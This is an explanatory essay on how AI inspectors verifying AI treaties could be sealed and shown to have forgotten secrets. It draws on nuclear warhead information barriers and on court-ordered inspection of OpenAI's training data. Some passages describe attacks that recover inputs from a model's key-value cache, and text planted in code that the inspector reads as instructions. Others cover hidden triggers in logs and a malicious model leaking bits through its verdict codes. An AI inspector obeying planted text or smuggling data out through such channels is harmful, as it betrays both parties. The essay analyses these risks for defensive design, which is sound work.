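# Sealed environments for AI inspectors, and how to verify that the inspector's memory was erased

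## What an AI inspector could remember, and what sealing and erasing mean

An AI inspector is a model, together with the software and hardware that run it, that reads material whose owner wants to keep it secret and returns only a short, pre-agreed answer. People who work on verifying AI agreements want such a machine because most of the rules worth having concern things that states and companies refuse to show each other: training code, training data, model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and records of what ran on which chips. Arms control has had this problem before. The 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground explosions, which, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out, were the category that required intrusive verification.

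A human inspector who reads secret files can remember them afterwards. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that software avoids this problem because engineers can write code that keeps and transmits nothing beyond what the job needs, and every party can inspect every byte of that code. This holds for ordinary programs, but a language model is mostly weights, which nobody can yet read through for hidden behaviour. With an AI inspector, protecting the secrets therefore depends more on the sealed environment it runs in and on what happens to that environment afterwards.

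### Two states and a limit on training runs

Suppose two rival states, such as the United States and China, agree that no training run may use more than a fixed amount of computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) works through three policy goals, one of which is a limit of this kind. Each state declares its large runs. To check a declaration, an AI inspector goes into the declaring state's data centre, reads the training logs and the code, and answers yes or no. The state that owns the logs is the inspected party (many authors say "prover"), the state that wants the answer is the inspecting party ("verifier"), and the answer is the verdict.

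The inspected party cannot settle doubts about its training compute by publishing one number. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that training compute is a function of the model's architecture and its training data. For an ordinary language model, this is roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token of data (a token is a word or a piece of one). A rival who doubts the total therefore wants the parameter count, the amount of data, and the code that shows the run did what the log records, all of which are trade secrets.

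Scher and Thiergart call the solution "AI-powered zero-knowledge work", in which an AI system does a great deal of work on sensitive data and outputs only a non-sensitive result. They borrow the term loosely from the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic protocol that shows a claim is true without revealing anything else. In November 2024 they rated the idea's feasibility as medium and estimated that it was one to four years away. They cautioned that a model capable enough for the job might not be trustworthy, and that models would have to resist jailbreaks (inputs written to make a model break its instructions) much better than they did then.

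The inspected party fears that its secrets will leak. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the inspecting party is a government working with all its domestic companies to steal weights, code and training data. An inspection machine works directly on the inspected party's most valuable material, and Cankaya reckons that even a leak of fewer than ten bits could matter. Many of the questions a rival laboratory would pay to have answered are yes-or-no questions, and one bit is enough to answer each of them.

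The inspecting party fears a rigged verdict, because its opponent might supply false logs or plant text in the code that the inspector reads as an instruction. It also has secrets to protect. Harack gives the example of a test for knowledge of biological weapons, which may itself have to contain such knowledge, and adds that a party that knows the questions can "teach to the test". A host who copied the inspector model could also practise against the copy in private until some set of doctored records passed. Both sides therefore need the machine's memory erased, and the wipe has to satisfy both of them.

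### Where the secret could remain

As an example, an inspector might have the same architecture as Llama 3 70B and read 131,072 tokens of logs and code before it answers. Llama 3 70B is an older model, but it is useful here because Meta published its dimensions.

| Where the secret could sit | Size in the example |
|---|---|
| The context (the text, stored as tokens) | about 280 kB |
| The key-value cache | about 43 GB |
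| Scratch files, notes and logs | about 2 MB per million tokens written |
| Fine-tuned state | about 42 MB for a small adapter, 140 GB for a full set of weights |
| Memory chips and disks | 80 GB on one H100 accelerator, often terabytes on a server's disks |
| Firmware chips | typically tens of megabytes or less |
| The verdict | one or two bits |

The context is everything the model has in front of it. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, Scher and Thiergart allow 17 bits for each, which gives the first figure. The key-value cache is less familiar and far bigger. As a transformer, the standard design for language models, reads a token, every layer computes two lists of numbers from it, a key and a value, and later tokens refer back to them. Serving software stores them to avoid computing them again. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the size per token as

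2 × layers × key-value heads × dimensions per head × bytes per number,

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. For 80 layers, 8 heads, 128 dimensions and 2 bytes, that is 327,680 bytes. Multiplied by 131,072 tokens it comes to 42.9 billion bytes, the same quantity that *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) gives as roughly 40 GiB in binary units. Designs differ a good deal. DeepSeek-V2, which compresses its keys and values, needs 69,120 bytes per token, or some 9 GB for the same reading.

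The cache is effectively a copy of the text, stored as numbers. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes three ways to recover a user's input from it. An inversion attack reverses the matrix multiplication that produced the keys and values, which in the first layer recovers the tokens directly. A collision attack tries candidate tokens until one matches the cache entry, which works because the same token in the same context yields nearly the same entry. An injection attack adds new input to the stolen cache so that the model's output reveals the contents. A later review, *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), reports that all three can reconstruct sensitive input, but *Shadow in the Cache* limits inversion largely to the first layer and to an older attention design that the 70-billion-parameter layout does not use.

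An attacker who has both the inspector's cache and its weights hardly needs a clever attack, because they can resume the inspection and ask something else. *KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) proposes deliberately saving caches as long-term memory for personal assistants. It explains that, under ideal arithmetic, restoring a saved cache and appending a question is mathematically identical to having the same model read the whole text again, followed by the question.

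Ordinary serving software also stores the cache in several places. Singh describes systems that divide it into blocks of typically 16 tokens, keep the cached opening of one request for reuse in the next, and move blocks from the accelerator's memory to the host computer's memory and then to solid-state disks. Freeing a block ordinarily only marks it as available, so the old bytes remain until new data overwrites them.

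Scratch files and logs are smaller, but an inspector that runs programs and takes notes will write its conclusions in them. One line of notes may hold what a rival would otherwise have to extract from a gigabyte of records. This category also includes crash reports and debugging traces, which software often writes automatically.

Fine-tuned state exists only if the inspector was trained during the inspection. An adapter is a pair of thin matrices whose product adds a correction to one of the model's large matrices. At rank 16, meaning 16 columns wide, and attached only to the query matrix in each of the 80 layers, adapters contain about 21 million numbers, or 42 MB. This storage size is an upper limit on what the adapters could hold about the secret, not an estimate of what they do hold.

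Hardware residue is the hardest entry to quantify. Memory chips lose their contents over seconds or minutes once power is cut. Flash drives contain spare cells that the operating system cannot address, and the drive's controller moves data among them to even out wear, so a file may survive in a cell that ordinary commands cannot reach. Cankaya lists this residual flash capacity among the open questions for wiping. Firmware, the built-in software of motherboards, network cards and drives, is stored on separate small flash chips, whose contents survive both a power cut and a disk wipe.

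An erasure method has to work against the smallest copy a thief could use, which can be much smaller than the largest sizes in the table. The 280 kB of tokens is enough to rebuild the 43 GB cache on any machine that runs the model, and a firmware chip can hold many copies of those tokens. A single training setting fits in a few bytes.

Only the verdict is meant to survive erasure. A yes or no carries one bit, and a third answer such as "unsure" raises that to about 1.6. The bits add up over repeated questions, so some designs set a leakage budget, a limit on the total bits that all the agreed outputs could carry. Failures count towards the budget because, as Cankaya notes, a deliberate malfunction that blocks a verdict can pass one bit each time.

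### Nothing left, and nothing remained

"The inspector forgot" means that nothing but the verdict left the machine during the inspection and that nothing remained in it afterwards. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) relies on the same two conditions, which it calls information-flow control and statelessness, to protect privacy when a model computes on several parties' private data. It lists both among the assumptions the parties must make, whereas in the treaty case both are in dispute.

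Erasure is worthless if containment has already failed. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for a different purpose, limiting the links between groups of chips to one megabit per second, which is far too slow for a large training run. Everything the inspector read would still pass through such a link in a little over two seconds. The cache would take about four days, but nobody would send it. A flawless wipe an hour later would destroy only one of the two copies. Containment without erasure is worth more, but someone has to guard the machine for as long as it holds the secret.

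Designers have two main ways to build the sealed environment, which only the verdict should leave. One is an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from all outside networks. In the example, this would be a locked room in the inspected party's data centre, with controlled ways to bring the evidence in and send the verdict out. People can check much of an air gap by looking, but data can also leak by routes other than network cables. Cankaya names radio emissions and power lines as the leaks with the highest capacity.

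A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, uses the processor itself to isolate data. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, an encryption engine encrypts data before it goes to memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it, so the data should stay protected even if an attacker controls the operating system. Using enclaves this way is called confidential computing. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes running generative models inside enclaves to get private judgments that several parties can verify.

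A distant party cannot see into an enclave, so it relies on remote attestation. The chip computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the software loaded into the enclave and signs it with a secret key stored in the hardware. The distant party then compares this hash with the hash of the program both sides approved. RAND also uses "attestation" more loosely, for assurances about a model's fairness or performance. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses the term in the narrow sense, for enclaves inside graphics processors, and suggests extending the approach to a whole data centre.

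The two designs differ in their trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the security claim to hold. For an enclave, this includes the chip's design, its manufacturer and the secrecy of its signing key. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but would not assume that it withstands a determined effort by the United States or China, the two parties in the running example.

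### Four kinds of evidence that the secret is gone

Deleted data leaves nothing to look at, so evidence of erasure is always indirect.

Attestation is the easiest evidence of erasure to obtain. Both sides approve a program whose last step is to delete its working data, and the chip's signature shows that only this program was loaded into the enclave. The signature doesn't directly show that the data was erased. That has to be inferred, and the inference fails if the program has a bug, if someone has extracted the signing key, or if secret data reached a log outside the enclave.

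Cryptographic erasure reduces the amount of data that must be destroyed. The machine encrypts everything it stores under one key and destroys the key at the end. A typical key is 32 bytes long, so destroying 32 bytes makes 43 GB of stored data unreadable, including data in spare flash cells, provided that no unencrypted data ever reached them. However, an observer who sees one copy of the key destroyed cannot tell from that alone whether another copy exists. This limit applies in some form to every promise of deletion.

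A proof of secure erasure tests the memory directly. The inspected party or its equipment fills the device with random data that cannot be compressed, then requests the contents of unpredictable locations. A device that can answer for its full capacity has no room for anything else. Cankaya estimates that this takes tens of minutes for the volatile memory of a group of servers and hours for their solid-state disks. The tester must know the device's true capacity. The proof also depends on the device being sealed, because it fails if the device can fetch its answers from another machine's memory. The tester must therefore either cut the device's connections or time its replies closely enough to detect the extra delay.

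Small amounts of hidden memory are also hard to detect with random challenges. If a device holds back a fraction *p* of its memory, *n* random challenges catch it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the sampling rule that Cankaya applies to audits in general. Hiding 280 kB in an 80 GB accelerator makes *p* about 3.5 in a million, so a 95 per cent chance of detection takes about 860,000 challenges. It may be simpler to read back the entire memory, or a fingerprint computed over all of it.

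Physical custody and destruction rely least on electronics. Either guards keep the machine locked up, or both sides watch it being shredded. Shredding destroys the data in firmware chips and spare flash memory that a software wipe can miss, but the witnesses must be sure that the shredded machine is the one the inspector used. Custody costs less but satisfies only the side that holds the machine. The inspected party would keep the inspector's weights and test questions, while the inspecting party would take home the other side's training logs. Unless they destroy the machine, the two sides would have to guard it together.

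## Nuclear warhead measurement: instruments built to forget

Since about 1990, physicists have been building machines that examine a nuclear warhead, report a one-word result and lose the rest of the data when switched off. A future treaty might call for inspectors to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead before its owner dismantles it. The plutonium and uranium inside emit gamma rays, and the number of rays at each energy, called a gamma spectrum, depends on the isotopes, mass and shape of the material. The spectrum is therefore good evidence of what the container holds, but a rival could also use it to work out parts of the design. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) explains that every nuclear weapon state treats the amounts and arrangement of these materials as highly sensitive.

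An information barrier records an object's spectrum inside a sealed box, runs a comparison there and shows only pass or fail. Some barriers test an attribute, such as whether the object contains more than an agreed mass of plutonium. Others compare the object with a template, the spectrum of a warhead both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one the inspectors picked at random from a missile. Template matching takes minutes where attribute tests can take hours, and it works with simpler detectors. However, the template is itself secret and must be kept intact between inspections.

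### From gamma rays to a verdict

Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, developed the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) between 1999 and 2001. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes a welded steel canister that holds two identical computers with a steel plate between them. The "red" computer handles the secret spectrum, and the "black" computer runs the operator's keypad and four-line display. The computers exchange light signals through pinholes in the plate.

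The operator first puts a tungsten shield in front of the detector and measures the background radiation. The red computer then calibrates its energy scale using two known peaks from thorium welding rods built into the detector. With the shield removed, the detector counts gamma rays from the object for a fixed time, and the program sorts them into 17 broad energy groups.

The program compares the object with the template using a chi-square test. For each group, it squares their difference and divides by the variance expected from counting noise and ordinary isotopic differences between warheads of one type. The average over the groups is near 1 when these are the only sources of difference. TRIS confirms the object if the average is below 4.

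The red computer reports the outcome as a whole-number code, and the black computer looks up the fixed message for that code. Seager and colleagues allow three exceptions, for exchanging cryptographic keys and software fingerprints, all before the red computer reads anything classified. A faulty red computer therefore cannot put a spectrum on the display. A maliciously programmed one could still signal through its choice of codes, but it would have only a short list to choose from.

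### What the machines kept

The red computer in TRIS writes its spectra to a RAM disk, a portion of volatile memory that software treats as a disk. The files disappear when the power goes off, so TRIS has no separate deletion step. The commercial analyser that counted the detector's pulses had a lithium backup battery that would have preserved a spectrum after shutdown, so Sandia replaced the battery with a resistor. The programs are stored on chips that the machine cannot rewrite.

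The template must survive when TRIS is powered off, so TRIS writes it to an iButton, a 64-kilobit memory chip in a steel can about the size of a small coin. Sandia planned to use a write-once version for real inspections. A digital signature on the template shows that nobody has replaced or altered it. The machine generates the signing key from two random numbers, one from each side, so neither side can forge a template alone, and the key is lost when the power goes off. The signature does not conceal the template, so anyone holding the iButton has the secret, and Seager and colleagues do not specify who stores the iButton between visits.

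Brookhaven National Laboratory had taken a different approach to memory in an earlier system, the Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology (CIVET). Its developers used it on warheads and warhead components in US government exercises, according to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (1999). CIVET keeps all its memory on four removable cards, as Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues (2001), in *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements*, describe:

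- The program card holds the agreed software, which the machine cannot modify. There is no operating system.
- The security card comes from the inspecting party. It holds a check code for each word of the program, and the processor stops if a word fails the check.
- The template card stays under the control of the inspected party, which the arms-control literature calls the host. The machine needs data from the security card to unscramble it, so reading a template takes a card from each side.
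- The working card is volatile memory, where the spectrum builds up during a measurement.

If these cards really are the only memory, pulling one out is enough to make sure the spectrum is gone. A Russian team led by the All-Russian Research Institute of Automatics looked for ways this might fail. It worried about memory chips disguised as capacitors or resistors, and pulse analysers small enough to hide inside the detector. Hidden volatile memory would need a hidden battery, so the team recommended measuring the voltage in each circuit after shutdown. Because that test would miss a disguised chip that keeps its data without power, the team also wanted every component checked against its specification.

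The UK-Norway Initiative began in 2007 as the first joint attempt at this problem by a nuclear-armed state and a state without nuclear weapons. The two countries' 2015 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, describes a battery-powered barrier that gives a pass if the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeds an agreed threshold. This is an attribute test, so there is no template to guard. The partners tried the barrier on plutonium samples at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 and on standard samples in 2014. They stress that the barrier is a research tool, and their paper does not explain how it clears its memory or who keeps it after use.

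The partners' field exercises show how a host would control the other places where inspectors might store information. Mykkeltveit (2012), in *Semiannual Technical Summary*, describes a 2009 exercise in which British inspectors visited a mock weapons laboratory in Norway, with a cobalt source standing in for the warhead. The hosts supplied the equipment for the secure area and took the measurements themselves while the inspectors watched. The hosts also collected phones and watches at the door, issued numbered notepads, and read every note before the inspectors left. But the inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts and could have made measurements unsupervised.

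Los Alamos scientists turned the approach to memory into a general design rule. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, require a system to be "unclassified at rest", meaning that no component holds sensitive information once the power is off. MacArthur (2000), in *Information Barriers*, describes an earlier Los Alamos design with a circuit that checks that no classified information is present when the barrier's doors open.

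### Spare copies go home, used machines stay

Under earlier missile treaties, US and Soviet inspectors brought their own radiation detectors. Seager and colleagues argue that a warhead barrier must come from the host, because protecting the design takes priority over everything else. The inspectors then have to rely on a machine that their opponent built and stored.

Each side wants to be the last to examine the machine in private, the host to rule out a hidden recorder and the inspectors to rule out a hidden switch that turns every result into a pass. MacArthur and colleagues propose a procedure that gives both sides most of what they want. The two sides design the machine together, and the host checks several identical copies. The inspectors then choose one copy at random for the inspection and take one or more others home, where they can dismantle them.

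The protection depends on the numbers. Suppose the host presents ten units and has rigged *k* of them. If the inspectors use one and take one home, the chance that they use a rigged unit and take home a clean one is

(*k*/10) × ((10 − *k*)/9),

which is highest, at 28 per cent, when the host rigs five. Taking three units home cuts the host's best chance to about 13 per cent. It never falls below 10 per cent, because a host who rigs a single unit has a one-in-ten chance that the inspectors use it, however many of the others they examine. More copies would reduce that chance further. All of this assumes that the examination at home would catch a rigged unit. If every copy has the same flaw and the examiners cannot recognise it, random choice is no help.

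The inspectors must also watch the chosen unit from the moment they select it. In a 2010 exercise with the roles reversed, Norwegian inspectors used the same method on tamper-evident seals. They picked two sets at random, took one away for destructive testing and left the other on the container. Mykkeltveit reports that the selection worked, but both sides lost sight of the seals at times before the host's staff applied them. MacArthur and colleagues concede that the practicalities of random selection "are not well understood".

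The copies that inspectors take home have never measured a warhead. Letting the used machine leave would mean trusting that none of its parts kept a trace of the measurement, and the Russian study of CIVET lists many that might. Even an honest host therefore has good reason to refuse, so inspectors cannot tell whether a refusal is meant to hide a rigged machine. Kütt and Glaser attribute the field's lack of success to the same conflict. A workable barrier would have to satisfy the host that it can measure real warheads safely and also give inspectors high confidence in the result, which could require access to the equipment afterwards. They write that no system in thirty years of work has met both conditions at once.

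### Electronics that both sides could trust

To check the software in TRIS, the inspector types in a number, and the machine combines it with all its stored code to compute a fingerprint. The inspector compares this with the fingerprint from an identical machine whose software is known to be correct. Using a new number each time stops the machine from replaying an old answer. But the check did not cover the data in a programmable logic chip in the first TRIS, as Merkle, Weber and colleagues acknowledge in *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System* (2010). For the second version, they wrote their own code to read out such a chip, 304 bits at a time. The length of the addresses implies that the chip could hold at most about 19 kilobytes of configuration data. That limit is more than twice the capacity of the button that stores a whole template.

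CIVET's developers at Brookhaven suggested that each side compile the software separately and compare the results byte by byte. This would reveal any difference between the two copies, but not something the compiler had added to both. The Russian team noted that it had no description of the commercial compilers and libraries CIVET relied on. The UK-Norway partners wrote their program in both Ada, a high-level language, and assembly language, which is much closer to the processor's own instructions, to see which version would be easier to authenticate. A Russian weapons laboratory in Snezhinsk evaluated Sandia's processor and then began developing its own, according to *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007).

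A group at Princeton tried two opposite approaches. The first used the Red Pitaya, a common commercial circuit board. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) argues that a widely used and intensively tested platform is easier to authenticate than unique hardware. But the board's processor and circuit design are proprietary, and it runs Linux. For the second approach, Kütt and Glaser built a barrier based on an Apple IIe computer and its 1970s processor, the 6502, which has 4,237 transistors where a modern processor has billions. Hobbyists have photographed the chip and reconstructed its entire circuit. The barrier's program is about 4,000 bytes long and needs less than 1,500 bytes of additional memory.

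The old computer was good enough for the job. It compares 12 energy groups by computing

χ² = Σ (*Mᵢ* − *Tᵢ*)² / *Tᵢ*,

where *Mᵢ* is the count for the measured object in group *i* and *Tᵢ* is the count in the template. In 150 measurements of a cobalt source and 150 of the same source with a little caesium added, the two sets of scores did not overlap. These were small laboratory sources, and Kütt and Glaser set the pass mark arbitrarily, since real parties would have to negotiate it.

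Kütt and Glaser argue for old hardware on the grounds that nobody in the 1970s would have planted a flaw in a processor to defeat a warhead inspection that no one had yet designed. This is persuasive for a chip that really dates from the 1970s, but manufacturers still produce the 6502, and a host could present a modern imitation as an old one. Inspectors would therefore have to authenticate the chip itself, and Kütt and Glaser planned to look into X-ray microscopy and ways of confirming a chip's age. Simple hardware can also leak information. The prototype stops after 262,144 counts, whereas TRIS stops after a fixed time. Anyone who timed the prototype's measurement could work out the count rate, and from that learn something about the amount of material, unless the procedure hid when the measurement ended.

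*Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a Sandia design that puts the red and black computers in separate enclosures and turns the circuit boards so that inspectors can X-ray them more easily. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024), also from Sandia, proposes dividing the red computer between the parties. The host supplies the hardware, the inspecting party supplies the program, and each brings its own black side. Any recorder hidden in the hardware would then stay with the host, which already knows the secret. The inspectors still have to trust the host's processor to run their program faithfully. Some 2026 designs for AI inspection try to avoid this problem by having no shared chip. No method accepted by both sides can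 yet prove that a device has no hidden functions.

### Reading a threshold and reading a model

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI chips would be no worse than ones that nuclear inspectors have managed. But this record comes from tracking nuclear material, counting missiles and detecting test explosions. Kütt and Glaser write that a lack of trust in the electronics has kept warhead confirmation measurements out of arms control. These measurements are the closest nuclear equivalent of an AI inspector, and they have been tried in prototypes and exercises but never used under a treaty.

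Some of the engineering would carry over to an AI inspector. Like TRIS, it could start from read-only storage, keep its working files in volatile memory and have no writable disk. The firmware chips in a modern server make the rule of "unclassified at rest" harder to meet. Fingerprinting also works on a model's weights, where it shows that the file in the machine is the one both sides approved, but not how the model will behave.

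An expert can read the whole 6502 program and follow what happens to every count. Nobody can do that with the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, which take up about 35 million times as much space. An auditor who wants to know why the barrier failed an object can look at 12 differences. The language model's verdict may depend on 131,072 tokens of logs and code in ways that its own explanation cannot reliably show.

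Tests with known answers are a weaker substitute for reading the program. The Russian team recommended reference samples just above and just below the plutonium threshold, and the parties to an AI agreement could prepare training logs with and without violations. But the team warned that a hidden feature might respond only to a specific trigger, such as a radioactive label on the object. For a language model, the trigger could be an unusual phrase in a code comment. No set of test logs could cover every possible phrase, and the host could include the trigger in the real logs because it writes them.

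Custody is also harder with an AI inspector. Both sides help to design a radiation barrier, so it contains nothing that must be kept from the host, and the inspectors lose little by leaving a used one behind. They could not as easily leave behind an AI inspector's weights and test questions.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) proposes that the inspected party should be able to verify what an inspection collected, retained and disclosed, but calls it conjecture whether monitoring of frontier AI computing can achieve this against a state. Verifying what was disclosed looks the most achievable of the three, because it does not depend on understanding the model. A small, readable program in the position of TRIS's black computer could accept three codes from the model and discard everything else. This would cap how much each answer could reveal, though it would not make the answer correct.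 The cap would hold even if the model were malicious, provided that the surrounding hardware gave information no other way out.

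## Court-ordered inspection of OpenAI's training data: sealed computers and disputed deletion

Warhead barriers have been used only in laboratories and exercises, but in the copyright cases against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, opponents have inspected real AI secrets under rules that a judge could enforce. The New York Times sued in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had copied millions of its articles. Other news publishers and groups of authors have brought similar cases. In American lawsuits, each side must show the other relevant evidence before trial, in a stage called discovery. The plaintiffs therefore inspected OpenAI's training data, which was both evidence and a trade secret. Their inspectors were lawyers and hired experts with search programs, not an AI model.

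### What could leave the locked room

OpenAI first agreed to an inspection of its training data in a California case brought by authors. Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) describes a secured computer, without internet or network access, in OpenAI's San Francisco office. According to Sterne Kessler's *Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation* (2025), the inspection protocol was one of the first written specifically for training data, and most such protocols follow the familiar rules for reviewing an opponent's source code.

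For the news cases in New York, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles the disputes over evidence, approved a similar agreement on 4 October 2024. Under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024), OpenAI provides a laptop in a secure room. The laptop has a network link to the computer that holds the training data, but no access to other unauthorised machines. The seal therefore depends on how OpenAI configures its network as well as on the locked door. The agreement has a rule for each thing that might cross the boundary:

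| What crosses | Rule | OpenAI's control |
|---|---|---|
| Search software, going in | The plaintiffs supply it seven days ahead | Approves and installs it, but may not refuse unreasonably |
| Phones, cameras, drives | Banned, except a device to collect notes at the end of the day | Supervises the copying |
| Notes, going out | May include match counts, file sizes and file names, but no training data and nothing encrypted | Supervises the copying |
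| Excerpts of data, going out | Limited portions, for court papers and expert reports | Has seven business days to release them or object |
| People | Sign a confidentiality agreement and a daily log | May turn away anyone without proper identification |

If the two sides cannot settle an objection to an excerpt, the plaintiffs can take it to the judge. OpenAI's staff may watch the inspectors from outside the room, but only to check for unauthorised copying.

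Far more information than a one-word verdict can leave this room. The agreement sets no fixed limit on the amount, and people decide case by case how much is reasonable. OpenAI also learns from each request for an excerpt which passages its opponents consider useful. The plaintiffs may save notes on the secured computer without losing the legal protection for lawyers' preparatory work, but that protection would not physically stop an OpenAI engineer from reading the notes.

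In January 2025 the California court widened access by ordering OpenAI to hand over an entire training dataset. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that OpenAI had argued for a "20,000-word solution" and warned that the full dataset would end up on a less secure system. The judge sided with the authors suing OpenAI but required a new security protocol, which the parties filed under seal.

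Courts cannot make an expert forget what they have learned, so they restrict who may see the material. The New York court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Protective Order* (2025) lets a party name up to five in-house lawyers to see highly confidential material, if they have no role in which they could use it for competitive or editorial decisions. In lawsuits brought by authors in the same court, the *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025), which Wang signed in March 2025, requires each side to investigate whether its experts have worked, or expect to work, for a company that develops AI models commercially. Rival states could not rely on career restrictions like these, because neither could enforce them on the other's staff.

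Under the authors' order, everyone who received protected material must return or destroy it within 60 days after the case and any appeals end, and certify in writing that they have kept no copies. They may, however, keep archival copies of court papers, transcripts, correspondence, and the work product of lawyers and experts. This exception covers an expert's notes, which could be the most revealing product of the inspection, just as an AI inspector's scratch file could be. The order doesn't provide for examining anyone's computers, so the evidence of destruction is the signed certification, backed by the threat of punishment for contempt of court. The inspection protocol for the news cases has no rule about wiping the inspection machines, which stay with OpenAI.

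### The search results erased on 14 November 2024

OpenAI gave the news plaintiffs two virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software on a larger one. In a later motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week of the inspection. They also alleged that OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had shut down searches that were still running.

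eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential* (2024) reports that by mid-November the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching the training data. On 14 November OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the two machines. OpenAI recovered most of the data, but without its folder structure and file names. eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* reports that the plaintiffs had to redo weeks of work. In a letter to the judge, quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*, the plaintiffs said they had "no reason to believe" that the erasure was intentional.

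OpenAI replied on 22 November that the plaintiffs had caused the problem. *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit* quotes OpenAI as saying that they had asked for a change to the machine's configuration, and that this change affected a drive meant only as a temporary cache. OpenAI saw no reason to think that any files had been lost. The two sides disagree mainly about who was to blame and how much the missing names mattered.

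This accidental erasure would have satisfied neither side of an AI agreement. OpenAI could recover most of the files, so a secret stored on the same drive would probably have survived too, but enough was missing to spoil the inspectors' work. The protocol required any request to release an excerpt to give the file name, path and line numbers, or otherwise identify exactly where the passage came from. A search result that had lost those details might not qualify.

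The plaintiffs could not have backed up all their results off-site. They could take their notes away each day, but any results that contained passages of training data had to stay on OpenAI's equipment. A second copy on a locked drive inside the room would have backed up those results without letting any data leave. The protocol does not provide for such a copy or specify who may reconfigure the machines during an inspection.

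A host can therefore destroy an inspector's work as well as its memory, but the harm depends on whether the inspector can repeat the work. The training data survived, so the plaintiffs lost time and money but not the evidence. An AI inspector could repeat its reading much faster than a team of lawyers, provided the host could not alter the records in the meantime.

Rerunning a crashed inspection carries its own risk if the host can see how each run is going. Suppose an AI inspector wrongly passes a host that is in violation 5 per cent of the time, independently on each run, and the host crashes every run that is about to fail it. With ten attempts, the host's chance of a wrongful pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The parties could reduce this risk by fixing the inspector's random choices in advance, so that a second run on the same records gives the same answer, and by treating repeated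 crashes as grounds for a challenge.

After the erasure, the plaintiffs argued that OpenAI was in the best position to search its own data, and they spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI, the party under inspection, would run itself. In a July 2026 motion asking the court to penalise OpenAI, the News Plaintiffs alleged that it had already searched for their content when it told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search the datasets efficiently. OpenAI replied that the publishers wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

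### Deleted chats that OpenAI had to keep

The second dispute concerned ChatGPT's output logs, the stored records of users' conversations. The publishers wanted them to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. When a user deleted a chat, OpenAI normally removed it from its systems within 30 days.

In January 2025 Wang refused to order the preservation of all output logs, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. When the publishers renewed their request, OpenAI had still not said whether it would do so. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ...". The order covered future deletions, including those requested by users or required by privacy law.

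In a letter dated the next day, OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that the order would make it disregard legal, contractual and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people, and that the deleted chats would add nothing useful to the tens of billions it had kept. In a second order on 16 May, Wang (2025) answered with a hypothetical user who gets around the Times's paywall through ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the evidence. If people with something to hide are more likely to delete their chats, the surviving chats, however many there are, will understate the copying.

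At a hearing later that month, Wang said the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). OpenAI then filed an objection with the district judge, Sidney Stein, calling the order sweeping and unprecedented. Stein rejected the objection on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

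A statistical comparison could test that inference. A sampling plan proposed in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft* called for keyword searches of five million rows of chats marked for deletion and five million rows from a control group. If the groups did not differ and one row in 10,000 contained a match, each sample would hold about 500 matches. The standard deviation of the difference would be about √(500 + 500), or 32, so a gap of 13 per cent would reach the usual threshold of two standard deviations. At one match in a million, each sample would hold only about five, and the chats marked for deletion would need more than twice as many matches as the control group to reach that threshold. MLex (2025) reports that Wang signed an agreed sampling order in August.

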